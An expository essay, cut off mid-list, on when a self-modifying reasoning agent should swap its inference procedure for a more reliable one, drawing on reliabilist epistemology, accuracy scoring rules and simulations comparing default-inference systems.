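# When should a self-modifying agent replace its way of reasoning with a more reliable one?

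## The choice an agent faces when it can rewrite its own reasoning

A self-modifying agent can change the program it uses to form beliefs and choose actions. People do this in a small way when they take a course in statistics and stop trusting anecdotes. A computer program with permission to edit its own code can go much further and replace the part of itself that draws conclusions. It must first decide which way of reasoning to use next. Reliabilism, a theory from epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief), seems to supply the answer. On this view, a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. If that is what makes reasoning good, the agent should apparently choose whichever way of reasoning produces true beliefs most often.

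Suppose a program answers questions about a city's transport using default rules, which state what normally happens but allow exceptions. Two of its rules are that rain normally brings slow traffic and that rain normally brings crowded trains, where "normally" means on most rainy days. When asked whether rain normally brings both together, the program answers yes, because it reasons that if A normally brings B and A normally brings C, then A normally brings both. A second reasoner, stored on the same disk, ignores the default rules and answers yes only if most of the rainy days in a log of past days had both. The program can overwrite its current reasoner with the second one and has to decide whether it should.

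The example involves three things that are easy to confuse. A belief is a single statement that the program stores and relies on, such as "the trains will be crowded today". An inference pattern is one form of step, such as combining two separate defaults into one. An inference procedure is the agent's whole method of reaching conclusions, including the order in which it applies its patterns and the point at which it stops and declines to answer. Two procedures can therefore share every pattern and still disagree because one stops earlier. P is the procedure an agent runs now, and Q is a candidate to replace it. If the program learns that today's trains are empty, it changes a belief but not P. Installing the log reader changes P itself, and therefore also changes how the program will answer future questions.

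### Goldman's reliabilism

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, traces the idea that reliable origins matter to knowledge back at least to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1931. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) gave the standard version for justified belief. He compared ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as poor, such as confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning. He argued that the poor ones produce error much of the time, while the good ones generally produce truth. He proposed that the justification of a belief depends on the reliability of the process that causes it.

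On this account, justification comes in degrees. A man who thinks he has seen a mountain goat has a better justified belief after a good look from thirty yards than after a glimpse from far away, and close looks are also wrong less often. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman left vague how reliable it must be, because he thought the everyday notion is vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above one half.

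He used "process" to mean a type of operation that maps input states to output states, rather than a single occasion of it. Only a type can have a property like "produces truth 80% of the time", because a single answer is either true or false. This definition of a process fits a piece of code better than it fits a human mind. P takes stored statements and a question and returns an answer, and one can run it a thousand times and count how many answers are true.

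A correct belief can therefore still be unjustified. In one of Goldman's examples, a man called Nelson believes a very complex truth of mathematics because of utterly confused reasoning. He has no justification for the belief, even though it could not have been false. Likewise, a correct answer from the transport program gives little reason to trust the program if the rule behind the answer usually fails.

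Inference needs a separate test from perception because good reasoning from false premises will often produce false conclusions. Goldman therefore introduced conditional reliability, which a process has if enough of the conclusions it draws from true beliefs are also true. In his theory, a belief from a process that takes no beliefs as inputs, such as seeing, is justified if that process is reliable. A belief from a process that works on other beliefs is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is at least conditionally reliable. Goldman called this view historical because every justified belief can be traced back to something like perception.

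A program's overall reliability can be much lower than its conditional reliability. Suppose the transport program draws 100 conclusions. In 60 cases every stored statement it used was true, and 54 of those conclusions were true. In the other 40 at least one stored statement was false, and only 10 of the conclusions were true. The program is right 64% of the time overall, but its conditional reliability is 54 out of 60, or 90%. An agent that looked only at the overall figure might replace a good reasoner when it should have corrected its stored statements. The two measures can also rank reasoners differently. A candidate that notices when stored statements conflict, and drops one of them before going on, could be more reliable than P overall but no more reliable when the premises are true.

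In a note, Goldman raised a further problem with judging reasoning one step at a time. A series of processes that are each reliable but imperfect may be very unreliable as a whole, yet his two principles would still count the final belief as justified. If each step is right nine times in ten, errors are independent and no later error cancels an earlier one, a chain of ten steps is right about 35% of the time. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem. That is a fair defence of his description, but it is little help to an agent deciding what to run, which has to care about the whole chain, and so about procedures as well as the patterns inside them.

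### What the agent need not be able to tell

On Goldman's account, whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it is reliable, not, at least not directly, on whether the believer can tell that it is. This view is a form of externalism, which holds that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to. Internalists hold that only what is accessible to the believer's own mind can count. On the externalist view, someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence but has forgotten that evidence may still hold a justified belief, even though they can't defend it.

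Beddor points out a consequence that many people dislike. Vision is reliable in our world but would be unreliable in a world full of mirages and other illusions, so two people could have exactly the same experiences while only one of them had justified beliefs. The same holds for inference. One copy of the transport program could run in a city where slow traffic and crowded trains come on the same rainy days, and another in a city where they mostly come on different rainy days. Both defaults can be true in both cities. The copies have the same code and stored statements and take the same step from two defaults to one, but only the first reaches a true conclusion. Neither could tell which city it was in by inspecting its own code.

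The best-known objection to externalism is the philosopher Laurence BonJour's 1980 case of a clairvoyant called Norman. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified, but simple reliabilism seems to imply that it is justified. One of several reliabilist replies is that people judge beliefs using a mental list of processes with good and bad track records, and that clairvoyance too closely resembles the bad ones. An agent that installs an excellent reasoner with no evidence about it is in almost the same position as Norman, and few people would recommend doing so, even if all the reasoner's later answers turned out to be true.

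Goldman did give the believer's evidence some role. In his example, Jones's normally trustworthy parents tell him falsely that his memories of being seven are fabrications left by amnesia, but he keeps believing the memories, which are genuine. Goldman agreed that Jones should not, and added the condition that a belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. He also recognized that "available" was vague, and asked whether scientific methods were available to people in pre-scientific ages. The word is clearer for an agent that has a candidate reasoner on its disk. But the condition covers only whether to keep a particular belief, and replacing the process that produces beliefs is a much larger change.

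### The simple switching rule

Reliability depends on which problems come up. Let D be the problem distribution, meaning how often each kind of problem arises, and let R(P) be the share of P's conclusions that are true over D. The simple switching rule is then:

Replace P with Q whenever R(Q) > R(P).

The rule sets no conditions on the agent's evidence, the size of the difference in reliability, or the drawbacks of changing. Reliabilism suggests the rule but doesn't include it. Goldman said at the outset that he was explaining the standards people already apply, not prescribing new ones. A year later, in *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, he said more emphatically that his reliabilism states when an already formed belief is justified and cannot guide a person who is still making up her mind, since she may not know what caused her beliefs or whether those causes are reliable. He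 compared it with the utilitarian principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. That principle may work for assessing acts yet leave a person with no idea what to do, because she cannot tell which act would produce the most happiness.

For guidance, he instead proposed a "doxastic decision principle" ("doxastic" means "about belief"). This is a function that takes a person's present condition, including beliefs, perceptions and apparent memories, and returns instructions about what to believe. A complete one is very close to what this report calls an inference procedure. Goldman held that the right principle is the one that would actually do best at gaining truth and avoiding error, whether or not anyone can identify it. He left open how to weigh truths gained against errors made. The switching rule goes beyond Goldman's definition of a right method, since an agent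 following it decides whether to change methods by comparing how often each one yields truth.

That step raises a difficulty that Goldman described in a related case. "If a proposition is true, believe it" has the form of a decision principle, and following it would produce no errors. But nobody can use it without already being able to tell which propositions are true. The switching rule, taken as an instruction, has the same problem, because it applies only if Q is actually more reliable, which the agent cannot check directly.

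In *Epistemic Norms*, the American philosopher John Pollock (1987) compared reasoning to riding a bicycle. Riders learn to turn the handlebars right when the bicycle leans right, but the brain has no direct access to the lean. The habit has to respond to sensations of balance from the inner ear and the rider's thoughts about leaning. In the same way, nobody can learn to draw an inference only when it is in fact reliable. Pollock therefore separated two proposals that reliabilists tend to blur. The first is to change how you reason when you discover that another way is more reliable, which he found eminently reasonable as far as it went. The second is to change whenever another way is more reliable, whether or not you have discovered that it is, which he said was "not a recommendation anyone could follow".

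Pollock thought his argument refuted externalism outright. That seems too strong for Goldman's 1979 theory, since Goldman never offered it as a guide, and Pollock himself allowed that standards that only assess might have a separate use. The argument does work against the simple switching rule, because a program can branch only on its own estimate of R(Q) and R(P), which may be wrong. A human engineer who chooses for the program also works from an estimate, though perhaps a better one.

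To follow the rule, an agent needs four things. It needs a score for each procedure that measures how often the procedure is right on problems like those the agent will meet. It needs a way to rank the procedures, which is harder when Q does better on some problems and worse on others, or scores well by refusing to answer most of them. It needs a reason to act on the ranking, because it could accept that Q is right more often and still not decide to run Q from now on. And it needs a way to find out a candidate's score and rank.

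### Finding out from where one is

For that last task the agent has only P. It can run tests, read logs and consult other programs, but it must use P to interpret the results. Goldman argued that this is unavoidable. If every choice of a principle for forming beliefs depended on beliefs produced by an earlier chosen principle, the chain of choices would go back forever. It does not, so any such choice ultimately depends on habits of belief that nobody chose. He quoted the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who held that inquiry can start only from "the very state of mind in which you actually find yourself".

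He also sketched how a creature might get from there to criticizing its own thinking. It predicts an event, sees that the event has not happened, remembers the prediction, and concludes that whatever produced it is somewhat unreliable. After doing this enough times, it can sort its ways of forming beliefs into better and worse, and propose rules to itself that avoid the worse ones. The transport program could do the same when it predicts slow traffic, reads a road sensor, finds the road clear, and lowers its rating of the default. But at each stage it relies on P to trust the sensor, to trust its own log of predictions, and to treat past errors as a sign of future ones. If P does any of these badly, the resulting ratings will be bad too, including the rating of Q.

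Goldman doubted that human beings face this choice often, since they mostly cannot decide what to believe. He allowed that the whole idea has no application if no belief-forming process can be deliberately influenced. His doubt does not apply to a self-modifying agent, which can change its procedure by writing a file, but such an agent may lose a safeguard that people have. In Goldman's picture, a person who adopts a new principle keeps the native habits that the principle does not displace, and can still use them to notice when it fails. An agent that completely overwrites its old procedure P with Q can check Q only by using Q itself.

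The agent also can't get far by checking whether each procedure endorses itself. Goldman considered the suggestion that a principle is right for a person if, applied to her present state, it requires her to believe that it is the best one. A principle based on scientific method might pass this test, but so might a principle of believing whatever seems to have been revealed. Both would then count as right, even though their instructions contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, has discussed the same circularity for an AI that rewrites its own inductive reasoning. An agent that tried to escape this circularity by proving its candidate procedure sound would run into limits from mathematical logic.

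## How the reliability of a procedure is measured

The scores compared by the simple switching rule depend on D, so the notation should include it. Let R(P, D) be the probability that a conclusion P draws on a problem from D is true. A problem consists of a question and the stored statements P has to work with, so R measures overall rather than conditional reliability. Problems that P declines to answer don't affect the score, because P draws no conclusion on them.

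For a procedure that answers everything, the score is a weighted average. If a share d1 of the problems are of one kind and P is right on a fraction r1 of them, and so on for the other kinds, then

R(P, D) = d1 × r1 + d2 × r2 + ...

The shares come from D and the fractions from P, so the score can change while the program stays the same. Suppose P is right on 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while Q is right on 90% of easy problems and 75% of hard ones. If 90% of the problems are easy, P scores 91.5% and Q scores 88.5%. If only half are easy, P scores 77.5% and Q scores 82.5%. They tie at 86.25% when three quarters are easy. An agent that measured both programs correctly on a mostly easy workload would therefore choose P, and would be using the less reliable program if it then moved to a mostly hard workload.

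If both procedures answer every problem, Q is more reliable on every mix of problems only if it does better on each kind. That is a demanding condition. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory show that no learning method beats any other in the extreme case where every possible pattern in the data counts equally. Researchers who rank patterns of inference by computer simulation also have to choose a D before they start.

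### Actual frequency and propensity

The word "probability" in the definition can mean two things. Goldman noted in 1979 that reliability could mean how often a process actually yields truth in the long run, or its propensity to do so, which also covers uses of the process that never happen. If the transport program has answered 1,100 questions, its actual frequency of true answers is based on those answers, perhaps together with the ones it will give later. Its propensity also depends on how well it would have answered on rainy days that the city never had.

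Actual frequency looks easier to work with because one can count it, and Goldman favoured it in some of his later work. But Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that it is much less definite than it seems, because reliabilists generally don't say which period counts. Suppose the program was right on 900 of its first 1,000 questions, but on only 50 of the next 100, after the city rebuilt its tram lines. It has been right 86% of the time over its whole history but only 50% of the time recently. Frise considers five ways to specify the period. A process might need a good record at every moment of its history, at one important date, within one fixed period, up to the present, or around the present.

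Frise objects to all of them, mainly with an argument about guessing. Most people are confident that guessing doesn't justify beliefs, so a reliabilist has to hold that guessing is unreliable. But perhaps our distant ancestors' senses took in information about their surroundings before they were conscious of it, and what felt like guesses drew on that information and were mostly true. If people have guessed rather little since then, guessing could still have a good overall record. A reliabilist who counts the whole past could therefore rule out this prehistory just by reflecting that guesses don't justify beliefs, and Frise thinks nobody can learn about prehistory that way. He makes the same argument about the future with a story in which most people end up living inside machines that simulate the life they want, so that perception eventually yields more false beliefs than true ones. Counting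 only a short fixed period around our own time would avoid both problems, but he finds that choice arbitrary.

This is awkward for a theory of justification, but an agent choosing a procedure can mostly ignore it, because the argument starts from firm verdicts about which beliefs are justified and the agent doesn't need such verdicts. The agent also has a good reason to measure reliability over the period in which it will use the chosen procedure, rather than any other. Past performance is evidence about reliability in that period.

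Frise also objects that some processes are so close to the threshold for reliability that a single true or false belief can push them across it, and that they may cross it repeatedly. This objection does apply to the simple switching rule, which has no threshold but makes the agent switch for any difference in reliability, however small. If P and Q have each been right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the agent takes the fraction of correct answers as each procedure's reliability, the next answer could trigger a rewrite and two more could undo it.

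A propensity does not change with each new answer. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), thinks that equating reliability with the actual record is like claiming that a newly minted coin, flipped once and then destroyed, must have been biased. Frise argues that propensities also have problems. If a propensity is a success rate across many possible worlds, we must still specify which worlds and which periods within them, and the range normally includes our own world, with its unknown past and future. If it is instead a basic logical relation between evidence and conclusion, he sees no good way to find its value. In practice, an agent can avoid much of this by explicitly specifying D, the range of problems. R(P, D) is then a propensity over that range, and the agent can estimate it by using its record as a sample.

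### Saying what the procedure is

To use R(P, D), one must also be able to say what P is, which is surprisingly hard for human beings. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree nearby and comes to believe that it is there. On Goldman's account, types of process are reliable or unreliable, but what happened in her eyes and brain belongs to endlessly many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judged from a maple-like appearance that a maple was near, which seems much more reliable. And she identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane), which is generally unreliable. The generality problem for reliabilists is to say which of these types determines whether her belief is justified.

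A reliabilist explains nothing if she picks whichever type fits the verdict she already wanted. Conee and Feldman compare this to saying that the "suitable" type of horse wins races, and then deciding after each race what made the winner suitable. They ask for a rule for choosing the type that is principled, gives defensible verdicts and remains a form of reliabilism, so it can't just sort beliefs by whether they have adequate evidence. They looked for such a rule in common sense, in science and in the context of a judgment, and concluded that the prospects were "worse than bleak". Everyday types are too broad, since a quick glance is enough to show that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. Scientific types are too numerous, since the same event is an electrochemical process, an organic process and a visual process.

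Lyons chooses the narrowest type that psychology recognizes. He starts with the algorithm, the steps by which a mind gets from inputs to outputs. For example, one can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, and each of these is a different algorithm. He then adds parameters, which are psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the algorithm is the same at every level of detail and every parameter has the same value. For Smith, the type would be something like visual recognition of natural objects at a given image size, contrast and level of attention. The day of the week is not part of the type because it does not figure in any psychological law.

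The theory implies that someone who is good at only part of a task can be equally justified in all their answers. Suppose a birdwatcher uses one algorithm for all birds but, without knowing it, identifies some species much more accurately than others. If no parameter differs between the species, Lyons holds that all her identifications are equally justified. He defends this with the case of someone who "multiplies" by adding. That person gets 2 × 2 right, but the answer is no better justified than the wrong answers the same method produces.

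This seems right as a judgment of the method, but it would be poor advice to an agent deciding what to run. If most of the birds outside the window belong to species that the method identifies correctly, the agent should take that into account. It can do so without defining a separate process for each species, because the mix of species is part of D. Likewise, P's 95% on easy problems and 60% on hard ones can be two results of one procedure.

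It is easier to identify which process a program is running than which one Smith is using, because the agent has the program's source code, while psychologists would have to discover Smith's algorithm. The agent is deciding whether to install a particular file, so it needs to score that file. The procedure also includes the program's settings and any numbers it has learned from data. If Q searches for ten seconds before answering during a test but has only one second in use, the agent has scored a different procedure from the one it will run.

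Dividing a program into smaller processes is harder. To stop people from dividing processes too finely, Lyons requires that no part of the mechanism could do part of the job by itself. He thinks damage that removed a brain's ability to recognize dogs would probably also remove its ability to recognize cats, so the two abilities share an algorithm. But a programmer can delete one row of a lookup table and leave the rest working. Lyons's test therefore seems to make every row a separate process that is either always right or always wrong, which is the sort of triviality he wanted to avoid. An agent that compares whole programs doesn't face this difficulty, but one that scores the inference patterns inside a program might.

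Reading a procedure's code also doesn't establish its success rate. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* contrasts two ways of justifying reliance on an algorithm. The first is to show how the algorithm's internal functions and variables produce its output. The second, which Durán defends as "computational reliabilism", is externalist. The distinction matters in cases like the transport program, whose two copies have the same code but are right in only one city.

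The code also doesn't determine D. Lyons sets that issue aside, remarking that a process might yield mostly true beliefs beside one group of rocks and fail a few feet away. Conee and Feldman also treat it as a separate task. They borrow a formula from the philosopher William Alston, on which a reliable process would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations "we typically encounter". To apply this to the transport program, someone would have to decide which situations are typical. A question about the 8:15 train on a wet Monday is a rush-hour question, a train question and a wet-day question, and the program may have a different success rate on each group. The file doesn't determine which group matters or how often users will ask such questions. The problem of choosing a type therefore also arises for the inputs, and Frise notes that both problems look like versions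 of the reference class problem, the old difficulty of deciding which group of cases to take a frequency from.

### Procedures that decline to answer

R(P, D) leaves out the problems that P does not answer, so a procedure can raise its score by answering fewer of them. Suppose P answers 100 of 1,000 problems and gets 99 right, while Q answers 900 and gets 810 right. P's reliability is 99% and Q's is 90%, but P's coverage is only 10%, compared with 90% for Q. The simple switching rule would keep P, leaving the agent with 711 fewer true beliefs than Q would give it. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman treated power, the capacity to produce true answers, as a standard separate from reliability.

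To trade one against the other, the agent has to decide how bad an error is. Let a true belief be worth 1, a false belief cost c, and no answer count as 0. P is then worth 99 − c and Q is worth 810 − 90c, so P comes out ahead only if

99 − c > 810 − 90c, which means c > 711/89, or about 8.

Moving from P to Q adds 711 true beliefs and 89 false ones, so the agent should stay with P only if the penalty for a false belief, c, is at least about eight times the value of a true one. A program that recommends which tram to catch probably shouldn't penalize errors that heavily, but one that decides whether a bridge is safe to open probably should. If each unanswered question also carries a penalty of 0.5, the break-even value of c rises to about 12.5. Neither D nor the procedures determine these penalties.

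Low coverage can also hide the fact that a candidate is more accurate on every kind of question. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. Q answers them all and is right on 96% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, for a reliability of 83%. P answers all the easy questions but only 50 of the hard ones. It is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones it answers, so it gets 505 out of 550, or about 92%. P has the higher score even though Q is more accurate on both kinds of question. An agent can catch this by comparing P and Q only on the questions that both answer. If the 50 hard questions are typical, Q would get about 515 of those 550 right, or 94%.

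### Scoring degrees of belief

Many programs report how confident they are in a claim instead of simply asserting it or declining to. Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that the usual idea of reliability cannot be applied to such reports unchanged, because a confidence of 70% that traffic will be slow is neither true nor false.

One repair is to measure how far each degree of belief (a number from 0 to 1) lies from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The simplest measure is the distance itself, but Dunn explains in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* that it rewards overconfidence. Suppose a program gives 0.7 to each of a set of statements, and 70% of them are true. Its average distance from the truth is 0.42. The average would fall to 0.3 if the program claimed certainty in all of them, so an agent trying to improve this score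 would do the same. The Brier score removes this incentive by squaring each distance before averaging. Lower is still better, and the program now gets 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.3 for claiming certainty. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that anyone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability expects them to score better than any others.

Dunn nevertheless argues that the Brier score does not measure reliability. He imagines a process that detects blue patches in trees and reports a blue jay with confidence 0.95, and a blue jay is there 95% of the time. Another process detects red patches and reports a cardinal with confidence 0.7, and it is right 70% of the time because some red patches are berries. Their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21. If the blue jay process instead reported confidence 0.6, with a jay still there 95% of the time, its score would be 0.17, which is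 lower, and so better, than the cardinal process's score. Dunn finds this absurd because the cardinal process makes the best possible use of a red patch, while the altered process wastes good evidence.

He prefers to measure reliability by calibration. A process is well calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a confidence of 0.7, about 70% are true, and likewise for other values. On this measure, the cardinal process does perfectly and the altered blue jay process does badly.

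Calibration is a poor guide to choice because a useless forecaster can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Another says "90%" on 30 mornings, and it rains on 24 of them. She says "10%" on the other 70, and it rains on 6. She is somewhat overconfident about rain, since only 80% of her 90% forecasts come true. But her Brier score is better, at 0.106 against 0.21 for the first forecaster. About 0.003 of her score comes from poor calibration, and the rest comes from the mixture of wet and dry days within each group of forecasts.

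In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew (2021) raises a related objection to both Dunn's and Tang's accounts of justification. He argues that neither account connects justification to anything of value in belief, so if they are right, it is mysterious why anyone should care about justification. The unvarying forecaster illustrates the objection for calibration.

For an agent choosing between P and Q, the Brier score seems a better measure than calibration as long as both procedures answer the same questions. Dunn's objection to the Brier score compares reports about jays with reports about cardinals, where the cardinal process scores badly partly because red patches are poor evidence. When two procedures answer the same questions, that difficulty affects both, and the original blue jay process correctly gets a better Brier score than the altered one. The objection has more force when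 the procedures choose their own questions, because one might score well just by reporting only on birds that are easy to identify. Calibration is still useful for diagnosis, because an agent can often correct a well-informed but overconfident forecaster by adjusting her numbers, but no adjustment will extract information from a forecaster who says the same thing every day.

### Reliabilism with degrees of belief

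In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), Beddor builds a scoring rule of this kind into reliabilism. He wants to combine reliabilism with Bayesianism, the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and change by conditionalization. A person conditionalizes when, on learning some evidence, they adopt the degrees of belief they previously had on the assumption that the evidence was true. Bayesians have long struggled to say which degrees of belief a person should start from. Someone who begins certain that the moon is made of green cheese can satisfy both rules and remain certain of it for life.

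Beddor's proposal is that starting degrees of belief are justified only if they are accurate enough, on average, across the situations relevantly similar to the believer's own. Where c is a set of degrees of belief and D is now a finite set of situations,

R(c, D) = (total accuracy of c over the situations in D) / (number of situations in D).

He can measure accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If D contains one rainy situation and one sunny one, a confidence of 0.9 in rain has accuracy 0.99 in the rainy situation and 0.19 in the sunny one, for an average of 0.59. A confidence of 0.2 averages 0.66. The best possible confidence is 0.5, which averages 0.75.

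More generally, for any strictly proper scoring rule, the most reliable starting point is to spread one's confidence evenly over the situations in D and give none to anything outside it. This is because the average accuracy of c over D equals the accuracy that a person with this even spread would expect c to have. Since the scoring rule is strictly proper, that person expects her own degrees of belief to be more accurate than any others. The even spread therefore has the highest average accuracy over D.

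A similar argument covers learning. Suppose half the situations are rainy and a look out of the window is right 90% of the time, whether it suggests rain or not. Someone who conditionalizes moves her credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 after looking, and her average accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.91. Beddor shows that no other way of updating does better on average, provided that she started from the even spread over D, learns only truths, can always tell what she has learned, and bases her response only on what she has learned. If she started elsewhere, the most reliable method is to ignore her own starting point and conditionalize the even spread over D. She may not be able to tell that she should, because conditionalizing her actual starting point looks best when she judges from that starting point.

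The result gives an agent a clear standard for probabilistic procedures, but the standard depends even more on D, which in Beddor's theory determines both how well a starting point scores and which starting point is ideal. He leaves open whether D should contain nearby situations or normal ones, and allows a version that weights some situations more than others. He also suggests that "accurate enough" means as accurate as the believer is able to be on the topic. If installing Q counts as something a self-modifying agent is able to do, merely having that better reasoner on its disk could make its current degrees of belief unjustified.

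### The new evil demon problem and the choice of D

The new evil demon problem is a more extreme form of the objection about a world full of illusions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a demon gives everyone in some world experiences exactly like ours, but the physical objects they seem to see are not there. Simple reliabilism again implies that the victims' beliefs about what they see are unjustified, although they respond to their experiences just as we do.

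Most of the replies amount to different choices of D. Goldman once proposed scoring a process by its success in our world, even when judging people in other worlds, which makes the beliefs of the demon's victims justified. Others score vision in the conditions normal for its use, which exclude demons, and get the same result. Some reliabilists score it in the victims' own world and accept that the beliefs are unjustified, though they may add that the victims are blameless. Still others hold that "justified" has two senses, one for each world, and that the victims' beliefs are justified in only one sense.

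The choice of D also affects the opposite case, in which a kindly demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking is reliable in the wisher's own world, so its results are justified if D is that world, but not if D contains only normal conditions. A reliabilist who uses normal conditions to count the deceiving demon's victims as justified therefore also has to count the wishful beliefs as unjustified, even though nearly all of them are true.

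The best choice of D depends on what the score is for. If we want to judge whether an engineer worked carefully on the transport program, it may be fair to score it in the city she built it for. But that score doesn't help an agent in a different city decide what to run next. The agent needs a D made up of the problems it will face, even though it can't be sure what they will be.

A possibility in which both procedures fail equally lowers their scores without changing their order. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that all its inputs are fabricated, in which case P and Q would both be wrong every time. On the mostly easy workload, this lowers P's score from 91.5% to about 82% and Q's from 88.5% to about 80%, so P still leads. The possibility of total deception may undermine a claim that P is reliable enough for its beliefs to be justified, but it gives the agent no reason to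 prefer Q.

More ordinary uncertainty about D can change which procedure ranks higher. Suppose the agent thinks that either 90% or 50% of next month's problems will be easy, and that the two are equally likely. It should then expect 84.5% from P and 85.5% from Q, so Q now ranks higher. The agent used P to make the estimate of D that produced this ranking.

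## Ranking patterns of inference by what they gain and what they risk

One can score an inference pattern, such as the transport program's step of combining two defaults into one, much as one scores a whole procedure. In *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference*, Schurz and Thorn (2012) compared four systems of patterns that start from statements of high conditional probability, such as "birds normally fly", which they take to mean that a high share of birds fly. The systems are called O, P, Z and QC. (System P is a standard name in logic and is unrelated to the current procedure P.) Each system allows every conclusion the previous one allows, and more. A bolder system can therefore yield more true and informative conclusions, but also more false or useless ones. Their simulations suggested that System Z, the second boldest, offers the best balance.

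### Four systems and one set of rules

Suppose a program stores four rules, adapted from an example in Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues, in *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance*:

- Birds normally fly.
- Birds normally have wings and feathers.
- Penguins normally are birds.
- Penguins normally don't fly.

Each rule holds in at least 95% of the cases it covers.

System O, which the philosopher James Hawthorne developed, is the most cautious. It allows a conclusion only if its probability is certain to be at least as high as that of the least probable rule behind it. For example, it allows the conclusion that feathered birds normally have wings, because at least 95% of all birds have both wings and feathers, and leaving out the featherless birds can only raise that share. But it doesn't allow the conclusion that birds normally fly and have wings. The birds that can't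 fly and the birds that lack wings might be different birds, so fewer than 95% might both fly and have wings.

System P adds this step, which is the one the transport program used for slow traffic and crowded trains. It also lowers the probability to match. At most 5% of birds don't fly and at most 5% lack wings or feathers, so at most 10% fail in either way and at least 90% both fly and have wings. In general, if e1 is the largest possible share of exceptions to one rule, e2 the largest for another, and so on, then

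lowest probability of the conclusion = 1 − (e1 + e2 + ... + en).

The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that the rules of System P yield exactly those conclusions for which this bound always holds. The bound weakens quickly as rules accumulate. Combining twenty rules that are each 95% reliable guarantees nothing, because 20 × 0.05 is 1. The bound is also weak when "normally" means only "on most days", as it did for the transport program. If 60% of rainy days have slow traffic and 60% have crowded trains, System P guarantees only that 20% have both, which is why the program's conclusion could be true in one city and false in another.

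Many ordinary inferences go beyond System P. Most people who know that birds normally fly would infer that brown birds normally fly too. System P doesn't license this inference, because brown birds could be a flightless 5% of all birds. System Z, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, does license it, because it treats a bird's colour as irrelevant unless the stored rules imply otherwise.

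To apply System Z, a program first sorts its rules into layers. A rule goes in the bottom layer if some possible case follows it without breaking any other stored rule. Both bird rules go there because a flying bird with wings and feathers that isn't a penguin breaks no rules. The penguin rules go in a higher layer because every possible penguin breaks some rule. A penguin that isn't a bird breaks one penguin rule, a flying penguin breaks the other, and a penguin that is a flightless bird breaks the rule that birds fly.

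The program then ranks possible cases by how exceptional they are. Cases that break no rule rank lowest, and the others rank by the highest layer in which they break a rule. System Z lets us conclude "A normally brings B" if all the lowest-ranked cases of A have B. The lowest-ranked brown birds break no rule, so brown birds normally fly. The lowest-ranked penguins break only bird rules, so penguins that are birds normally don't fly. But a penguin without wings ranks no higher than one with wings, because both already break a bottom-layer rule by not flying. System Z therefore doesn't let us conclude whether penguins normally have wings.

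System QC, short for "quasi-classical", treats each rule as if it had no exceptions and allows any conclusion that then follows by ordinary logic. Penguins are birds and birds have wings, so penguins normally have wings. Birds also fly, so System QC concludes that penguins normally fly, despite a stored rule that they normally don't. If the four rules in this example had no exceptions, penguins could not exist. Ordinary logic allows any conclusion about something that cannot exist, so System QC also allows the conclusion that penguins are normally made of stone.

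### Where the guarantees end

Schurz and Thorn also applied System P's bound to the extra conclusions of Systems Z and QC, although neither system guarantees it. System Z gives a lower bound of 95% on the share of brown birds that fly, but the true share could be as low as zero. In *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, Thorn and Schurz (2016) state an assumption that restores the guarantee. In this example, the assumption is that the share of brown birds that fly is at least as high as the share of all birds that fly. This nearly assumes the conclusion, so an agent that could check it would hardly need System Z.

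System QC needs exceptions to be extremely rare compared with the cases that the conclusion is about. Any case in which a QC conclusion fails must be an exception to at least one of the rules behind it. Suppose these exceptions make up at most 1 in 10,000 of all cases, and the conclusion is about 1 in 100 of all cases. Then it fails in at most 1% of those. If the exceptions could make up 10% of all cases, the same reasoning guarantees nothing. For "penguins normally fly", System QC gives a lower bound of 90%, because the conclusion uses two rules with bounds of 95% each, but the stored rule about penguins implies that the true figure is at most 5%.

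### How the simulations worked

A bound without a guarantee might still usually be close to the truth. To find out, Schurz and Thorn generated artificial worlds at random and compared the bounds with the true probabilities. Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, repeated these simulations with an additional score. Each run had four steps:

1. The computer took four yes-or-no features, which allow sixteen kinds of case. It drew a random number between 0 and 1 for how common one feature was, then two numbers for how common the next was with and without it, then four for the next and eight for the last. These fifteen numbers fixed the probability of every kind of case.
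2. It picked between one and four premises at random from the statements whose true probability in that world reached a set minimum, which ranged from 50% to 99.99%. A statement could have any combination of features, or their absence, on either side, as long as no feature appeared twice. There are 464 such statements.
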